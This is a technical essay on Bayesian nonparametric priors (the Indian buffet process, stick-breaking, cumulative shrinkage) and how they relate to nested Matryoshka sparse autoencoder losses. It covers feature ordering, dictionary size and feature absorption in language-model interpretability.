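The stick-breaking construction starts with a stick of length 1. The first step breaks it at a random point and keeps a fraction ν₁, the second keeps a fraction ν₂ of the piece kept, and so on. The length kept after each step is the probability of the corresponding feature. If the fractions are 0.8, 0.5 and 0.9, the probabilities are 0.8, 0.4 and 0.36. They always decrease, so the first m features are the m most common ones.

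Each fraction has mean α/(1 + α), so π_k has mean (α/(1 + α))^k. For α = 2, the means are 0.67, 0.44, 0.30 and so on, and they sum to 2, the expected number of active features. A larger α slows the decline. At α = 40, the hundredth feature still has a mean probability of 0.085.

The discarded pieces in the example have lengths 0.2, 0.4 and 0.04, and if the breaking goes on forever, the lengths of all the discarded pieces add up to 1. Teh and colleagues show that these lengths are the class probabilities of a Dirichlet process, an older model that sorts data into an unlimited number of classes. The lengths need not decrease, and in the example the second piece is longer than the first. Because they sum to 1, they suit a model in which each input belongs to exactly one class, so a sentence could be classed as "French" or "legal writing" but not both. The feature probabilities of the IBP don't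 have to sum to 1, and an input can have both features.

The sorted order ranks features by frequency. If m_k of N inputs have a feature, the posterior for the feature's probability is Beta(m_k, 1 + N − m_k), according to Teh and colleagues. For a feature that is active on 5,000 of 500 million inputs, the posterior mean is 0.00001 and the standard deviation is about 1.4% of the mean. Sorting features with thousands of activations by posterior probability is therefore nearly the same as ranking them by activation count.

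The strictly decreasing order of feature probabilities comes from one construction of the beta process. Other constructions give the same prior with the features in a looser order. Paisley, Blei and Jordan (2012), in *Stick-Breaking Beta Processes and the Poisson Process*, generate features in rounds, with a Poisson(α) number of new features in each. Every feature has its own stick, and the probability of a feature from round i is the length of the i-th piece broken off. In the version that corresponds to the basic buffet, the breaks are uniform and the mean probability halves with each round. A second-round feature is still more common than a given first-round feature in a quarter of cases. Teh and Görür, in *Indian Buffet Processes with Power-law Behavior*, describe a construction that lists features as the customers discover them, so common features tend to come early but need not.

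### From a binary matrix to a dictionary

The simplest complete model that Griffiths and Ghahramani build on the IBP is *linear-Gaussian*. Each feature has a direction, each input is the sum of the directions of its active features, and every coordinate carries independent Gaussian noise:

X = ZA + noise

X has one input per row, and the rows of A are the feature directions, so A is the dictionary. The noise has variance σ_X². The entries of A have a Gaussian prior with mean zero and variance σ_A². Given Z, the posterior mean of the dictionary is

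(ZᵀZ + (σ_X²/σ_A²) I)⁻¹ ZᵀX

This is ridge regression, which is ordinary least squares with a penalty that shrinks the estimates towards zero. For a feature that never occurs together with another, the estimate is the average of the m inputs that have the feature, multiplied by m/(m + σ_X²/σ_A²). If the two variances are equal, the estimate is half as long as that average for a feature seen once and 90% as long for a feature seen nine times. The directions of rare features are therefore shorter and less certain, while an SAE usually gives every direction length one.

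In this model a feature contributes the same amount wherever it is active. An SAE's features have varying values, so to match it, ZA has to become (Z ⊗ V)A, where V holds the values and ⊗ is the entry-by-entry product. V then needs a prior on positive numbers. Griffiths and Ghahramani review models with Gaussian or Laplacian values, which can also be negative.

The prior also sets a higher threshold for using rare features. With the rest of Z and the dictionary fixed, a feature is more likely to be on than off for an input only if turning it on lowers the squared error by more than 2σ_X² ln((N − m)/m), where m is the number of other inputs that have the feature. The logarithm is 2.2 for a feature active on a tenth of inputs and 11.5 for one active on one in 100,000. TopK does not distinguish rare features from common ones, because it compares only the sizes of the values.

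Griffiths and Ghahramani tested the model on 100 artificial images of 6 × 6 pixels, each the sum of some of four shapes, plus noise. Their algorithm started with one feature and quickly settled on four, which matched the shapes. They also used 100 photographs of scenes that contained up to four objects: a banknote, a Klein bottle, a prehistoric handaxe and a mobile phone. They first reduced each photograph to 100 numbers. The algorithm found about seven features. The four most common perfectly indicated which objects were there, but three of them were active when an object was *absent*. The remaining features captured small shifts in the objects' positions. So the model can find the right number of distinctions without representing them the way a person would.

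### The prior at the size of an SAE

Those tests had 100 inputs and a handful of features. A realistic dictionary is the one Bussmann and colleagues used, with 65,536 features and an L0 of 40. If the data consist of 500 million tokens, each with one activation vector, then setting α = 40 gives the right L0. H_N is about 20.6, so the expected number of different features is 40 × H_N, or about 824.

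The stick-breaking formula gives nearly the same number. The mean probability of the k-th feature is (40/41)^k, which falls to one in 500 million at about position 811. At position 65,536 it is about 10⁻⁷⁰³.

More data would hardly help, since doubling the number of tokens adds only about 28 features. Raising α to about 3,180 would bring the expected total to 65,536, but then about 3,180 features would be active on each input. In the basic IBP, α controls both the L0 and the size of the dictionary, and here the two need very different values of α.

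This does not stop the model from using more features, because the data can outweigh the prior. Under the prior, about 92 features should be active between 1,000 and 10,000 times in the 500 million tokens. If there were 10,000 of them, the surplus would lower the prior probability by a factor of about 40 for each feature. That penalty is small for a feature that improves a thousand reconstructions, but it matters much more for one with only a few activations. The mismatch mainly shows that the basic IBP poorly describes what such a dictionary contains.

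Ghahramani and colleagues had already called the link between the two quantities undesirable, and added a second parameter, the *concentration* c, to remove it. Customer i now takes an old dish with probability m_k/(c + i − 1) and tries a Poisson(αc/(c + i − 1)) number of new ones. The average number of dishes per customer is still α. A larger c makes customers share fewer dishes, so the total grows. With α = 40 and c = 107, the expected total is about 65,700.

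Teh and Görür add a third parameter, σ, which lies between 0 and 1. Customer n + 1 takes an old dish with probability (m_k − σ)/(n + c) and tries a Poisson number of new ones with mean

α × (c + σ)/(c + 1) × (c + σ + 1)/(c + 2) × … × (c + σ + n − 1)/(c + n)

Lowering every count by σ hurts rare dishes the most, and customers try more new dishes to make up for it. When σ is above zero, the total grows like N^σ instead of like a logarithm. For c = 1 and large N, adding up the new dishes gives a total of

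(α/σ) (N^σ/Γ(1 + σ) − 1)

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. With α = 40 and σ = 0.3, the total is about 60,300. The general growth formula in *Gibbs-type Indian buffet processes* (Heaukulani and Roy, 2015) leaves out the small correction and gives about 60,500.

It would be easy to read too much into this agreement with 65,536. At σ = 0.2 the total is about 11,800, and at σ = 0.4 it is about 340,000, so a suitable σ can match almost any dictionary. The researcher also chose the size of the SAE in advance, so 65,536 is not a measurement of how many features the language model has. How the features divide between common and rare is more informative. These are the expected numbers under each version, all with α = 40:

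| Share of inputs on which a feature is active | Basic IBP (c = 1, σ = 0) | Higher concentration (c = 107, σ = 0) | Power law (c = 1, σ = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10% | 92 | 0 | 98 |
| 1% to 10% | 92 | 840 | 220 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 92 | 6,700 | 450 |
| 0.01% to 0.1% | 92 | 9,500 | 900 |
| 0.001% to 0.01% | 92 | 9,800 | 1,800 |
| Total seen in 500 million inputs | 824 | 65,700 | 60,300 |

A high concentration leaves almost no features active on more than a tenth of inputs and gives thousands of features medium frequencies. The power law changes the common features little, but each tenfold drop in frequency adds roughly twice as many features as the one before. Most of the 60,300 features are active on fewer than one input in 100,000.

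### Which version fits measured frequencies?

Words follow the power law well. Teh and Görür treated each word as a feature and each document as an input, and fitted the model to messages from 20 online newsgroups. The best σ averaged 0.47, with a concentration of 4.1. When they fixed σ at zero, the best concentration rose to 25.9 to allow for the many rare words, and the fit was visibly worse. The better fit helped little when they used the models to assign documents to newsgroups. With a fifth of the documents for training, the power-law version was right 79.9% of the time and the version with σ fixed at zero was right 78.7% of the time. With three fifths, both scored 85.5%.

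Some SAE features respond to a single word, so a similar pattern is plausible for them. Peter and Søgaard found a power law in the importance of SAE features, but this does not determine the distribution of their frequencies. A feature can be important because it is active often or because its values are large.

The smaller Matryoshka SAE of Bussmann and colleagues allows a rough check. Of the 32 features active per input, 22 came from the first 2,304 features and 10 from the other 34,560, so each feature in the larger group was active about once in 3,500 inputs on average.

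With α = 32 and the same 500 million inputs, adjusting either the concentration c or σ can bring the expected total to 36,864 features. If σ = 0, c must be about 73, and the rarest 34,560 features together supply 7.6 active features per input, so each is active on average once in about 4,500 inputs. If c = 1, σ must be about 0.28, and the rarest 34,560 together supply only 0.01, so each is active on average once in almost three million inputs. The high-concentration version is far closer to the trained SAE.

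The comparison is approximate, because the nested loss does not sort strictly by frequency and the later groups may include some common features. But under this power-law prior, all the features active on less than 10% of inputs supply only about 7.4 of the 32. To reach 10, the later groups would need features active on more than 10% of inputs, which the nested loss tends to put early. A power law with a higher concentration, as in the fit to words, could do better than one with c = 1.

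Training may also have changed the frequencies. The SAE had a fixed number of features and an extra loss term that discouraged inactive ones, so its rare features could be active more often than they would be in a dictionary with no fixed size. A direct test would fit c and σ to the activation counts of every feature in several SAEs of different sizes.

Such a fit would not require choosing the parameters by hand. Battiston and Luo (2025), in *An Infinite BART Model*, use the three-parameter prior to decide which decision trees apply to which observations. Because Z is sensitive to the three parameters, they give each one its own prior and infer the parameters from the data. Heaukulani and Roy describe a wider family, including versions in which the number of features is random but finite, and recommend choosing among them by experiment.

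In all three versions in the table, the number of active features per input follows a Poisson(α) distribution. With α = 40, about 95% of inputs would have between 28 and 52 active features. Teh and Görür note that it seems difficult to obtain a power law for this number with priors of this type. BatchTopK fixes only the average number of active features per input, so an SAE trained with it could have many more active features on some inputs than any of these priors make likely.

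## Is a nested dictionary what these priors describe?

A stick-breaking prior and a nested loss both order features, so a nested dictionary might be an approximation to the Bayesian model that takes less compute. If so, the nested loss should roughly match the negative log-probability of some model with such a prior. Most of this question can be answered with algebra and small worked examples. The few relevant experiments used related models on images rather than language-model activations.

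### An ordinary SAE as a most-probable code

For an SAE without nesting, the code with the lowest loss is also the most probable one, which statisticians call the *maximum a posteriori* or MAP estimate. If the Gaussian noise has variance σ² in every coordinate and each feature value independently follows an exponential distribution with mean μ, the negative log-posterior, multiplied by 2σ², is

‖x − (Df + b)‖² + (2σ²/μ)(f₁ + … + f_n) + constant

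The weight of the L1 penalty is 2σ²/μ, so a strong penalty amounts to assuming noisy activations or small feature values.

Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) point out in *Priors in Time* that summing penalties over tokens makes the tokens' codes independent under the prior. In the language models they tested, the activations of the previous 500 tokens explained up to 80% of the variance in the current token's activation. The exchangeability of the IBP causes much the same problem, so this finding doesn't favour either approach.

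The L1 prior is also an odd description of a sparse code. An exponential variable is never exactly zero, so a code drawn from this prior would have every feature active. Zeros appear only in the most probable code. The IBP is more realistic because it gives each feature a nonzero probability of being off. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) notes that TopK and BatchTopK SAEs have no sparsity penalty. TopK corresponds to a flat prior over all codes with at most K active features.

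None of these priors orders the features, because swapping two of them changes neither the error nor the penalty. The stick-breaking prior would order them, because a rarer feature must remove more error to be worth turning on. A feature active on 30% of inputs must remove at least 1.7σ², and one active on 5% must remove at least 5.9σ². A nested loss has no such thresholds and uses the prefix errors to order the features instead.

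### Frequency and energy

The stick-breaking prior ranks features by frequency, while a nested loss ranks perpendicular features by average squared value, or *energy*. Features A and B, which are perpendicular and never occur together, come out in opposite orders:

| | Feature A | Feature B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of inputs on which it is active | 30% | 5% |
| Value when active | 1 | 4 |
| Energy | 0.3 | 0.8 |
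| Position under the stick-breaking prior | 1 | 2 |
| Position under a nested loss | 2 | 1 |

With equal weights on the two prefixes, the nested loss is 0.15 if B comes first and 0.40 if A does. The stick-breaking prior ranks A first regardless of their values. If B's value were below about 2.45, the nested loss would also put A first, even with both frequencies unchanged.

The difference matters for parent and child features, because ranking by frequency never puts a child before its parent, but a nested loss can. Suppose a parent has value 1 on 10% of inputs, and on 4% of inputs a child with a perpendicular direction is also active, with value 3. The best single direction for reconstruction is then about 21 degrees from the child and 69 degrees from the parent, so the first feature mostly represents the child. *HiPACE* (2026) makes a similar point about its own model of parents and children.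 The shortest prefix contains whichever direction reconstructs best, and ensuring that this is the parent requires a further assumption about the data or the training.

### Why the posterior isn't nested

The stick-breaking prior is nested in one sense. Each new fraction affects only its own feature and later ones, so the distribution of the first 100 probabilities is the same whether the list stops at 100 or at 100,000.

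A finite model with K features lacks this property. If we sort its probabilities, the ratio of the second-largest to the largest follows a Beta(α(K − 1)/K, 1) distribution, which depends on K. With α = 2, the second-largest probability averages 0.33 for two features and 0.44 for infinitely many.

However, sorting only relabels the features. *Generalized Cumulative Shrinkage Process Priors with Applications to Sparse Bayesian Factor Analysis* (Frühwirth-Schnatter, 2023) proves that sorting turns a broad class of exchangeable priors into ordered ones without any added constraint. The sorted and unsorted versions give every dataset the same probability, whereas swapping two features between groups in a Matryoshka SAE generally changes the loss.

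The posterior isn't nested even when the prior is. In an earlier example, a parent was active alone on 30% of inputs and together with its child on another 10%. With only one feature, the best direction tilts about 17 degrees from the parent towards the child. With two features, the model can use the true dictionary, in which the first feature points exactly along the parent. So adding a second feature changes the posterior for the first. Nothing in the Bayesian model requires the first feature to reconstruct the inputs alone.

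A nested loss uses the same first feature for both tasks. Give the two prefixes equal weight, and let the second feature supply whatever is missing when the child is present. If the first feature tilts by an angle θ, the nested loss is

0.3 sin²θ + 0.05(1 − sin 2θ)

This is smallest at about 9 degrees, roughly midway between the best feature for a dictionary of one and the true parent.

### A model with a random cut-off

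Nested dropout suggests a model that comes closer to the nested loss. Rippel and colleagues interpret the error of each truncated code as a Gaussian negative log-likelihood. To turn this into a single model, suppose that each input has a code f and a random cut-off m, which has probability p(m). Only the first m features contribute, and Gaussian noise with variance σ² is then added. If x̂_m is the reconstruction from the first m features, the likelihood is a weighted average of Gaussian densities:

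p(x | f) = Σ_m p(m) N(x; x̂_m, σ²I)

By Jensen's inequality, the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms. Therefore

−log p(x | f) ≤ (1/(2σ²)) Σ_m p(m) ‖x − x̂_m‖² + constant

The sum on the right is a nested loss with weights p(m), so training with this loss lowers an upper bound on the model's negative log-likelihood. In a Matryoshka SAE with five equally weighted prefixes, each cut-off has probability 1/5. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) describes each prefix as a sub-SAE, and in those terms the model is a mixture of sub-SAEs with shared parameters.

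The bound can be very loose, though. It is exact only when all prefixes reconstruct the input equally well. Suppose there are two equally likely cut-offs, and the short prefix leaves a squared error of 1 while the long one leaves none. Without the constant, the two sides are:

| Noise variance | Exact negative log-likelihood | Nested loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.5 |
| 0.05 | 0.69 | 5 |

As the noise decreases, the exact value approaches ln 2, or 0.69, however badly the short prefix reconstructs, because the long prefix, which had probability one half, can account for the input. The nested loss keeps growing because it weights the cut-offs by p(m) even when the input makes one of them much more plausible. The pressure on every prefix to reconstruct the input well on its own therefore comes from the bound, not from the model.

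Cui, Mao and colleagues (2021), in *Variational Nested Dropout*, let the cut-off depend on the input. They describe it with a chain of on–off variables in which each unit can be on only if the previous one is. The first unit is always on, and the probability that a later unit is on is a product of fractions, the same formula as in stick-breaking. The resulting codes are still very different, because the IBP flips a separate coin for each feature. If the fractions for units 2 and 3 are 0.8 and 0.5, the units are on with probabilities 0.8 and 0.4 in both models, but the combinations differ:

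| Units that are on | Chain | Separate coins |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| 2 only | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| 3 only | 0 | 0.08 |
| Neither | 0.20 | 0.12 |

SAE codes look more like the separate coins, since a late feature can be active when most earlier ones are inactive. The chain describes only where the nested loss truncates those codes. Cui and colleagues used the chain in an autoencoder with dense codes. The autoencoder generated blurred, regular digits from short codes and sharper digits in more varied styles from longer ones.

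### The infinite restricted Boltzmann machine

*An Infinite Restricted Boltzmann Machine* (Côté and Larochelle, 2015) introduces the closest thing to a random cut-off model with no fixed size. A restricted Boltzmann machine (RBM) is a two-layer network that assigns a probability to every possible binary image. In the ordered version, each image has its own cut-off, only hidden units up to the cut-off can be on, and each further unit adds a penalty. Côté and Larochelle point out that this is a mixture of RBMs of every size with shared weights. To compute an image's probability, they sum over the cut-offs, whereas a nested loss would average the errors.

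The number of units can be infinite because the penalties make larger cut-offs increasingly unlikely. Beyond the last trained unit, each additional unit multiplies the cut-off's weight in the sum by a constant below 1, about 0.993 at the setting used, so the infinite sum converges. Training adds units as needed, and weight regularization keeps the number of trained units finite.

They tested the models on handwritten digits and on silhouettes of objects. The last two columns show the average negative log-likelihood on test images, where lower is better:

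| Model | Hidden units (digits / silhouettes) | Digits | Silhouettes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RBM | 500 / 500 | 86.50 | 119.05 |
| Ordinary RBM | 2,000 / 2,000 | 85.03 | 118.29 |
| Ordered RBM | 500 / 500 | 88.15 | 114.99 |
| Infinite RBM | 1,208 / 915 | 85.65 | 121.47 |

The infinite RBM grew to a workable size automatically, and ordering the units worsened the fit little or not at all. But not every prefix of its hidden units worked alone. Côté and Larochelle found stretches of the hidden layer where the cut-off rarely fell, because the units there were useful only together with later ones. A nested loss with a boundary in such a stretch would penalise this arrangement. The cut-off also depended on the image, and tended to come earlier for simple characters such as "1" than for complex ones.

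*On better training the infinite restricted Boltzmann machines* (2017) reports that the fixed order also made neighbouring units strongly dependent on each other, because each new unit started learning jointly with the one before it. The remedy was to keep changing the order during training, so the units no longer have a stable ranking.

Côté and Larochelle stress that their model is not based on a Bayesian formulation. It has infinitely many units, but it doesn't put an IBP or any other nonparametric prior on them. An infinite ordered model therefore need not involve the IBP.

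### The Indian buffet without noise

One can also derive a loss from the IBP. *MAD-Bayes* (Broderick, Kulis and Jordan, 2012) does this for the linear-Gaussian model, X = ZA + noise, by seeking the most probable Z and A as the noise variance σ² goes to zero.

With a fixed α, every input could end up with a feature of its own, because even tiny errors become extremely improbable. To prevent this, they make α shrink along with the noise:

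α = exp(−λ²/(2σ²))

The IBP probability of Z contains one factor of α for each feature in use. If K⁺ features are in use, those factors contribute K⁺λ² after taking the negative logarithm and multiplying by 2σ². The factors that depend on how often each feature occurs do not contain σ², so their contribution goes to zero. What remains is

‖X − ZA‖² + λ²K⁺

This loss contains a single reconstruction error, from the full dictionary, and a fixed penalty for each feature. It has no prefix terms, and reordering the features doesn't change it. The penalty no longer depends on how often a feature is used, so a feature used once adds as much to the loss as one used a million times. The loss also has no penalty for each activation, so it does not directly favour a low L0.

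Some of this comes from how Broderick and colleagues take the limit. If the feature probabilities themselves shrink as exp(−c_k/(2σ²)), each activation of feature k adds c_k to the objective, and different values of c_k can preserve an order. But a prior on Z still can't add prefix errors, because it doesn't involve the data or the feature directions. *MAD Bayes for Tumor Heterogeneity Feature Allocation with Non-Normal Sampling* (2014) replaces Gaussian noise with a binomial likelihood and obtains a similar objective, with a measure of fit plus a penalty on the number of features.

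The loss without noise ranks features more like a nested loss than like the prior it came from. For 1,000 inputs with features A and B from the table above, dropping A would add 300 to the total squared error, and dropping B would add 800. If λ² is between 300 and 800, the best dictionary contains only B. Below 300, it contains both. Lowering λ² therefore adds perpendicular features in order of energy, from highest to lowest.

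When features overlap, the larger dictionary from a lower charge may not contain the smaller one from a higher charge. In Section 2's example, two equally common unit vectors are 30 degrees apart. With 1,000 inputs, a charge below 67 gives the two true features, while a charge between 67 and 933 gives a single feature midway between them, which is not in the larger dictionary. Changing the charge is therefore like training separate SAEs of different sizes, whereas a nested loss forces the sizes to share features.

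Broderick and colleagues also give a simple algorithm for minimising their loss. For each input, it switches each existing feature on or off to reduce the error, then proposes a new feature equal to whatever remains unexplained and keeps it if that lowers the loss. After each pass through the inputs, it recomputes the directions by least squares. The algorithm always stops but may stop at a poor solution, so they run it from several starting points.

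A loss closer to that of an SAE penalizes both activations and features. Zhao, Tang and Li (2026), in *On the Sparsity-Storage-Accuracy Tradeoff in Parsimoniously Activated Dictionary Learning*, add an L1 penalty and a penalty proportional to each feature's largest value across the data. They derive this loss as a MAP estimate under a model with an extra variable for whether the data use a feature at all. It doesn't order the features either. They also make a rare direct comparison, using small greyscale image patches from CIFAR-100 and 128 features in each dictionary. A dictionary with an IBP prior had a reconstruction error of 0.119, against 0.104 for a JumpReLU SAE. The gap is small, about one standard deviation of the SAE's result across ten runs (0.016).

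### Priors that shrink later features

If we rewrite the nested loss, it turns out to contain a kind of prior after all. Let the weights w_m sum to one, and let x̄ be the weighted average of the prefix reconstructions. Then

Σ_m w_m ‖x − x̂_m‖² = ‖x − x̄‖² + Σ_m w_m ‖x̂_m − x̄‖²

The first term on the right is an ordinary squared error. The second doesn't contain the input x, so it can act as a negative log-prior on the code.

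Suppose the directions are perpendicular and have length one. W_j is again the total weight of the prefixes that contain feature j, so the feature contributes g_j = W_j f_j to the average. The second term then becomes the sum of g_j²(1 − W_j)/W_j, which corresponds to a Gaussian prior on g_j with variance σ²W_j/(1 − W_j), cut off at zero if values can't be negative. For five equally weighted prefixes, the variance is infinite for features in the first group and 4σ², 1.5σ², 0.67σ² and 0.25σ² for those in the next four. So the implied prior shrinks the contributions of later features but doesn't specify how often they are active.

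For perpendicular features, this shrinkage affects only the order. The best g_j is W_j times the value that would reconstruct the input exactly, and dividing by W_j to recover f_j cancels the shrinkage. When features overlap, the second term also contains products of different features and depends on the angles between their directions, so it is no longer a prior that someone could write down before learning the dictionary.

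Statisticians have developed priors with a similar effect, which Grushanina (2023) covers alongside the IBP in *A Review of Bayesian Methods for Infinite Factorisations*. They mostly come from factor analysis, where every input has a value for every feature, usually drawn from a Gaussian with variance 1. A feature's energy is then the squared length of its direction, so shrinking later directions orders features by energy.

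Bhattacharya and Dunson's *multiplicative gamma process* does this with a running product. The entries of direction h have variance proportional to

1/(δ₁ × δ₂ × … × δ_h)

where δ₁ follows a Gamma(a₁, 1) distribution and the later factors follow Gamma(a₂, 1). If the factors are mostly above one, later directions get shorter. Many users followed the advice that a₂ > 1 is enough for this, but Durante (2016) shows in *A note on the multiplicative gamma process* that it isn't. With a₁ = 1 and a₂ = 1.1, the median of this expression rises from 1.44 for the first feature to 2.20, 3.35 and 5.12 for the next three, so the prior favours longer directions later in the list. The mean falls from one feature to the next only if a₂ > 2, and it halves each time if a₂ = 3.

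In *Bayesian cumulative shrinkage for infinite factorizations*, Legramanti, Durante and Dunson (2019) raise the further problem that the same two parameters also determine how strongly the prior shrinks the important features. Their alternative, the *cumulative shrinkage process*, separates the two effects. Each feature is either active, with a size drawn from a broad distribution, or almost zero. The probability of being active falls along the list and is a product of Beta(α, 1) fractions, as in the stick-breaking construction of the IBP.

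The cumulative shrinkage process uses the same formula as the IBP for a different purpose, so it does not link the IBP to ordering by size as it appears to. The IBP flips a coin for each feature on each input, so α is the expected L0, whereas this process flips one coin per feature for the whole dataset, which makes α the expected number of features in the dictionary. With α = 40, the dictionary would have about 40 features. To expect 65,536, the size of an SAE, we would need α = 65,536. Feature 2,048 would then be active with probability 0.97 and feature 65,536 with probability 0.37, so the prior would barely distinguish early features from late ones.

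Legramanti and colleagues also bound the effect of truncation. The probability that any feature beyond position H has a noticeable size is at most α(α/(1 + α))^H, which is about 0.0005 for α = 5 and H = 50. This bound applies to the prior, before any data are observed, so it does not imply that shorter prefixes of the fitted dictionary can reconstruct the data on their own.

A linear autoencoder is the clearest case where a shrinkage prior and a nested loss give the same result. Bao, Lucas and colleagues (2020), in *Regularized linear autoencoders recover the principal components, eventually*, compare two ways of ordering its hidden units. One penalises the squared weights of each unit more heavily than those of the previous one, which amounts to a Gaussian prior whose variance shrinks with each unit. The other is nested dropout averaged over all cut-offs. The growing penalty recovers the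 ordered axes of principal component analysis at its optimum, as nested dropout does, provided that the penalties are not too large.

The loss can favour the right order only slightly. If the data have variances 4 and 1 along two axes, and the penalties on the two units are 0.1 and 0.2, the loss is 0.5575 with the axes in the right order and 0.5800 with them reversed. Bao and colleagues found that, with both methods, gradient descent quickly learned the right subspace but was slow to find the individual axes within it. On artificial data with a large number of hidden units, neither method came close to the right axes within 50,000 passes. Large nested dictionaries may have a similar problem, although sparse codes change the optimisation.

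The agreement does not hold for sparse features that overlap. In the example with two vectors 30 degrees apart, a weak shrinkage prior with room for two features gives the true dictionary, because a shared feature would leave an avoidable error on every input. With equally weighted prefixes, the nested loss is lower with the shared feature. Reducing the noise doesn't remove this difference, because the variance of the implied prior is proportional to σ². The nested penalty therefore keeps the same strength relative to the reconstruction error, whereas a fixed prior loses influence as the measurements become more precise.

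## Do these priors prevent feature absorption?

Researchers train Matryoshka SAEs largely to reduce absorption, but an IBP prior on its own would usually encourage it. A factorised prior favours features that switch on independently, which a parent and child don't do. This conclusion comes from a derivation, because nobody appears to have measured absorption in a Bayesian feature model. For nested losses, there are experiments as well as derivations.

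### How absorption lowers the loss

Suppose a parent is active on 20% of inputs and its child on 5%, always together with the parent. With the true features, L0 is 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.25. With absorption, as in the "Lily" example, the parent fires only on the 15% of inputs without the child, and L0 falls to 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.20.

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, named the effect and reproduced it in a small SAE. Their artificial data had four perpendicular features in 50 dimensions, one active on 25% of inputs and the others on 5% each. When all four were independent, an SAE with four features and an L1 penalty recovered them perfectly. They then let one of the rare features (the child) fire only when the common one (the parent) did, without changing the child's overall frequency. The SAE's feature for the parent stopped firing whenever the child was present,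 and the direction it learned for the child became a mixture of the two. The SAE still learned the two independent features correctly.

They also prove that the L1 penalty rewards every step towards absorption. Let p and q be the perpendicular directions of parent and child, and let δ run from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption). The parent's encoder weights are p − δq, and the child's direction in the dictionary is q + δp. On the input p + q, the parent has value 1 − δ and the child has value 1, so the reconstruction is

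(1 − δ)p + (q + δp) = p + q

for every δ. The values sum to 2 − δ, so the penalty falls steadily as δ grows. If every direction must have length one, the sum is 1 − δ + √(1 + δ²), which also falls all the way. L0 behaves differently. Both features count as active until δ reaches 1, so only full absorption lowers it.

### The first-letter test

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so a test for absorption needs a parent feature that people can check. Chanin and colleagues used the first letter of a word. A feature for "starts with S" should fire on every word that begins with S, and features for particular S words are its children.

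One of the SAEs that Chanin and colleagues examined for Gemma-2-2B had a "starts with S" feature, but it did not fire on "short". A feature for variants of the word "short" fired instead. This second feature had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the "starts with S" direction, about a fifth of the main feature's, but its activation was about five times as large, so it contributed a similar amount of that direction. When the model had to name the first letter, setting this feature to zero had a far larger effect than removing any other. The effect disappeared when they removed the "starts with S" component from the feature, so the model was relying on the absorbed content.

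To measure absorption across many words, they first train a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that reads the activations directly, for each letter. They then find the main SAE features that recognise the same letter, adding an extra feature to this set only if it raises the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by more than 0.03. Next, they collect the words that the probe classifies correctly but for which none of the main features activate, and estimate how much each remaining feature affects the model's answer.

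They count a word as absorbed if the most influential feature has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe and its effect is at least 1.0 larger than the runner-up's. The *absorption rate* is the number of absorbed words divided by the number of words the probe classifies correctly.

Absorption occurred in every language-model SAE tested, including hundreds of publicly available ones, and was more common in wider and sparser SAEs. The measured rate is probably an underestimate, because the metric misses cases where several features share the parent's content or where the parent still fires weakly. The metric also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because by then the model has moved the information about the letter to a later position.

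*SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for SAEs, uses a variant that gives partial credit. For each word, let A be the contribution of the absorbing features along the probe's direction, and M the contribution of the main features. The absorption score is

A / (A + M)

averaged over the words that the probe classifies correctly, with a score of zero for words that show no absorption. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) points out that measuring contributions directly, instead of removing features one at a time, makes the score more consistent across layers.

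*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports this kind of average alongside a stricter measure, *full absorption*, which counts a word only if all the main features are inactive and a single other feature accounts for at least 40% of the probe's reading. The paper also extends the test from first letters to families of concepts. Scores from different papers may therefore not be comparable. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) audits the SAEBench metrics more generally.

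### What a factorised prior prefers

Everything in this part is a derivation. The negative base-2 logarithm of a prior probability is a cost in bits, and each extra bit halves the probability. If a feature is active with frequency p, its on–off pattern costs an average of

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits per input. Under a factorised prior, the costs of the features simply add up.

| Case | Parent active | Child active | L0 | Bits per input |
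|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common parent, true features | 20% | 5% | 0.25 | 1.008 |
| Common parent, absorbed | 15% | 5% | 0.20 | 0.896 |
| Very common parent, true features | 90% | 30% | 1.20 | 1.350 |
| Very common parent, absorbed | 60% | 30% | 0.90 | 1.852 |

In the first case, absorption saves 0.112 bits per input without lowering the likelihood. In the linear-Gaussian model, switching on p and q together gives the same sum as switching on a single feature with direction p + q. Since the reconstructions are equal, the comparison depends only on the prior, which assigns higher probability to the absorbed features.

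The table treats the frequencies as known, whereas the IBP averages over them, but the result is nearly the same. In the IBP, a feature that is active on m of N inputs contributes a factor of (m − 1)!(N − m)!/N! to the probability of the matrix. For 1,000 inputs, these factors make the absorbed matrix about 5 × 10³³ times as probable (a difference of about 112 bits). Adding a concentration or power-law parameter makes little difference when there are many inputs, because the frequencies still determine most of the log probability.

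The prior on directions favours the true features, since p + q is longer than q. If the prior is Gaussian and a typical direction has length one, encoding the longer direction takes about 1,660 more bits for Gemma-2-2B, whose activations have 2,304 dimensions. But those bits are needed only once, while absorption saves bits on every input. The total saving exceeds 1,660 bits after about 15,000 inputs, and SAEs train on hundreds of millions.

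The child's cost is the same with or without absorption, so for a parent with frequency P and a child with frequency C, the prior favours absorption whenever

H(P − C) < H(P)

H rises until the frequency reaches one half and then falls symmetrically, so the condition is equivalent to 2P − C < 1. It always holds if the parent is active on at most half of the inputs. It fails in the second case in the table. A parent that is almost always on is predictable and so takes few bits to encode, and silencing it on a third of its inputs makes it much less predictable. The prior therefore favours the true features by 0.50 bits per input, although absorption would still lower L0. Few features are common enough for the prior to protect them in this way. Under the basic IBP with α = 40, the expected number of features active on more than half of the inputs is only about 28.

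The prior favours absorption because it assumes that features are independent. In the first case, an input has neither feature, the parent alone, or both. Describing an input takes at least 0.884 bits on average. The true features need 0.124 bits more than this under the prior, which equals their *mutual information*, a measure of how much one feature reveals about the other. The absorbed features are almost independent and need only 0.012 bits more than the minimum. A prior that made the child conditional on its parent could describe the true features in 0.884 bits, which would remove the advantage of absorption.

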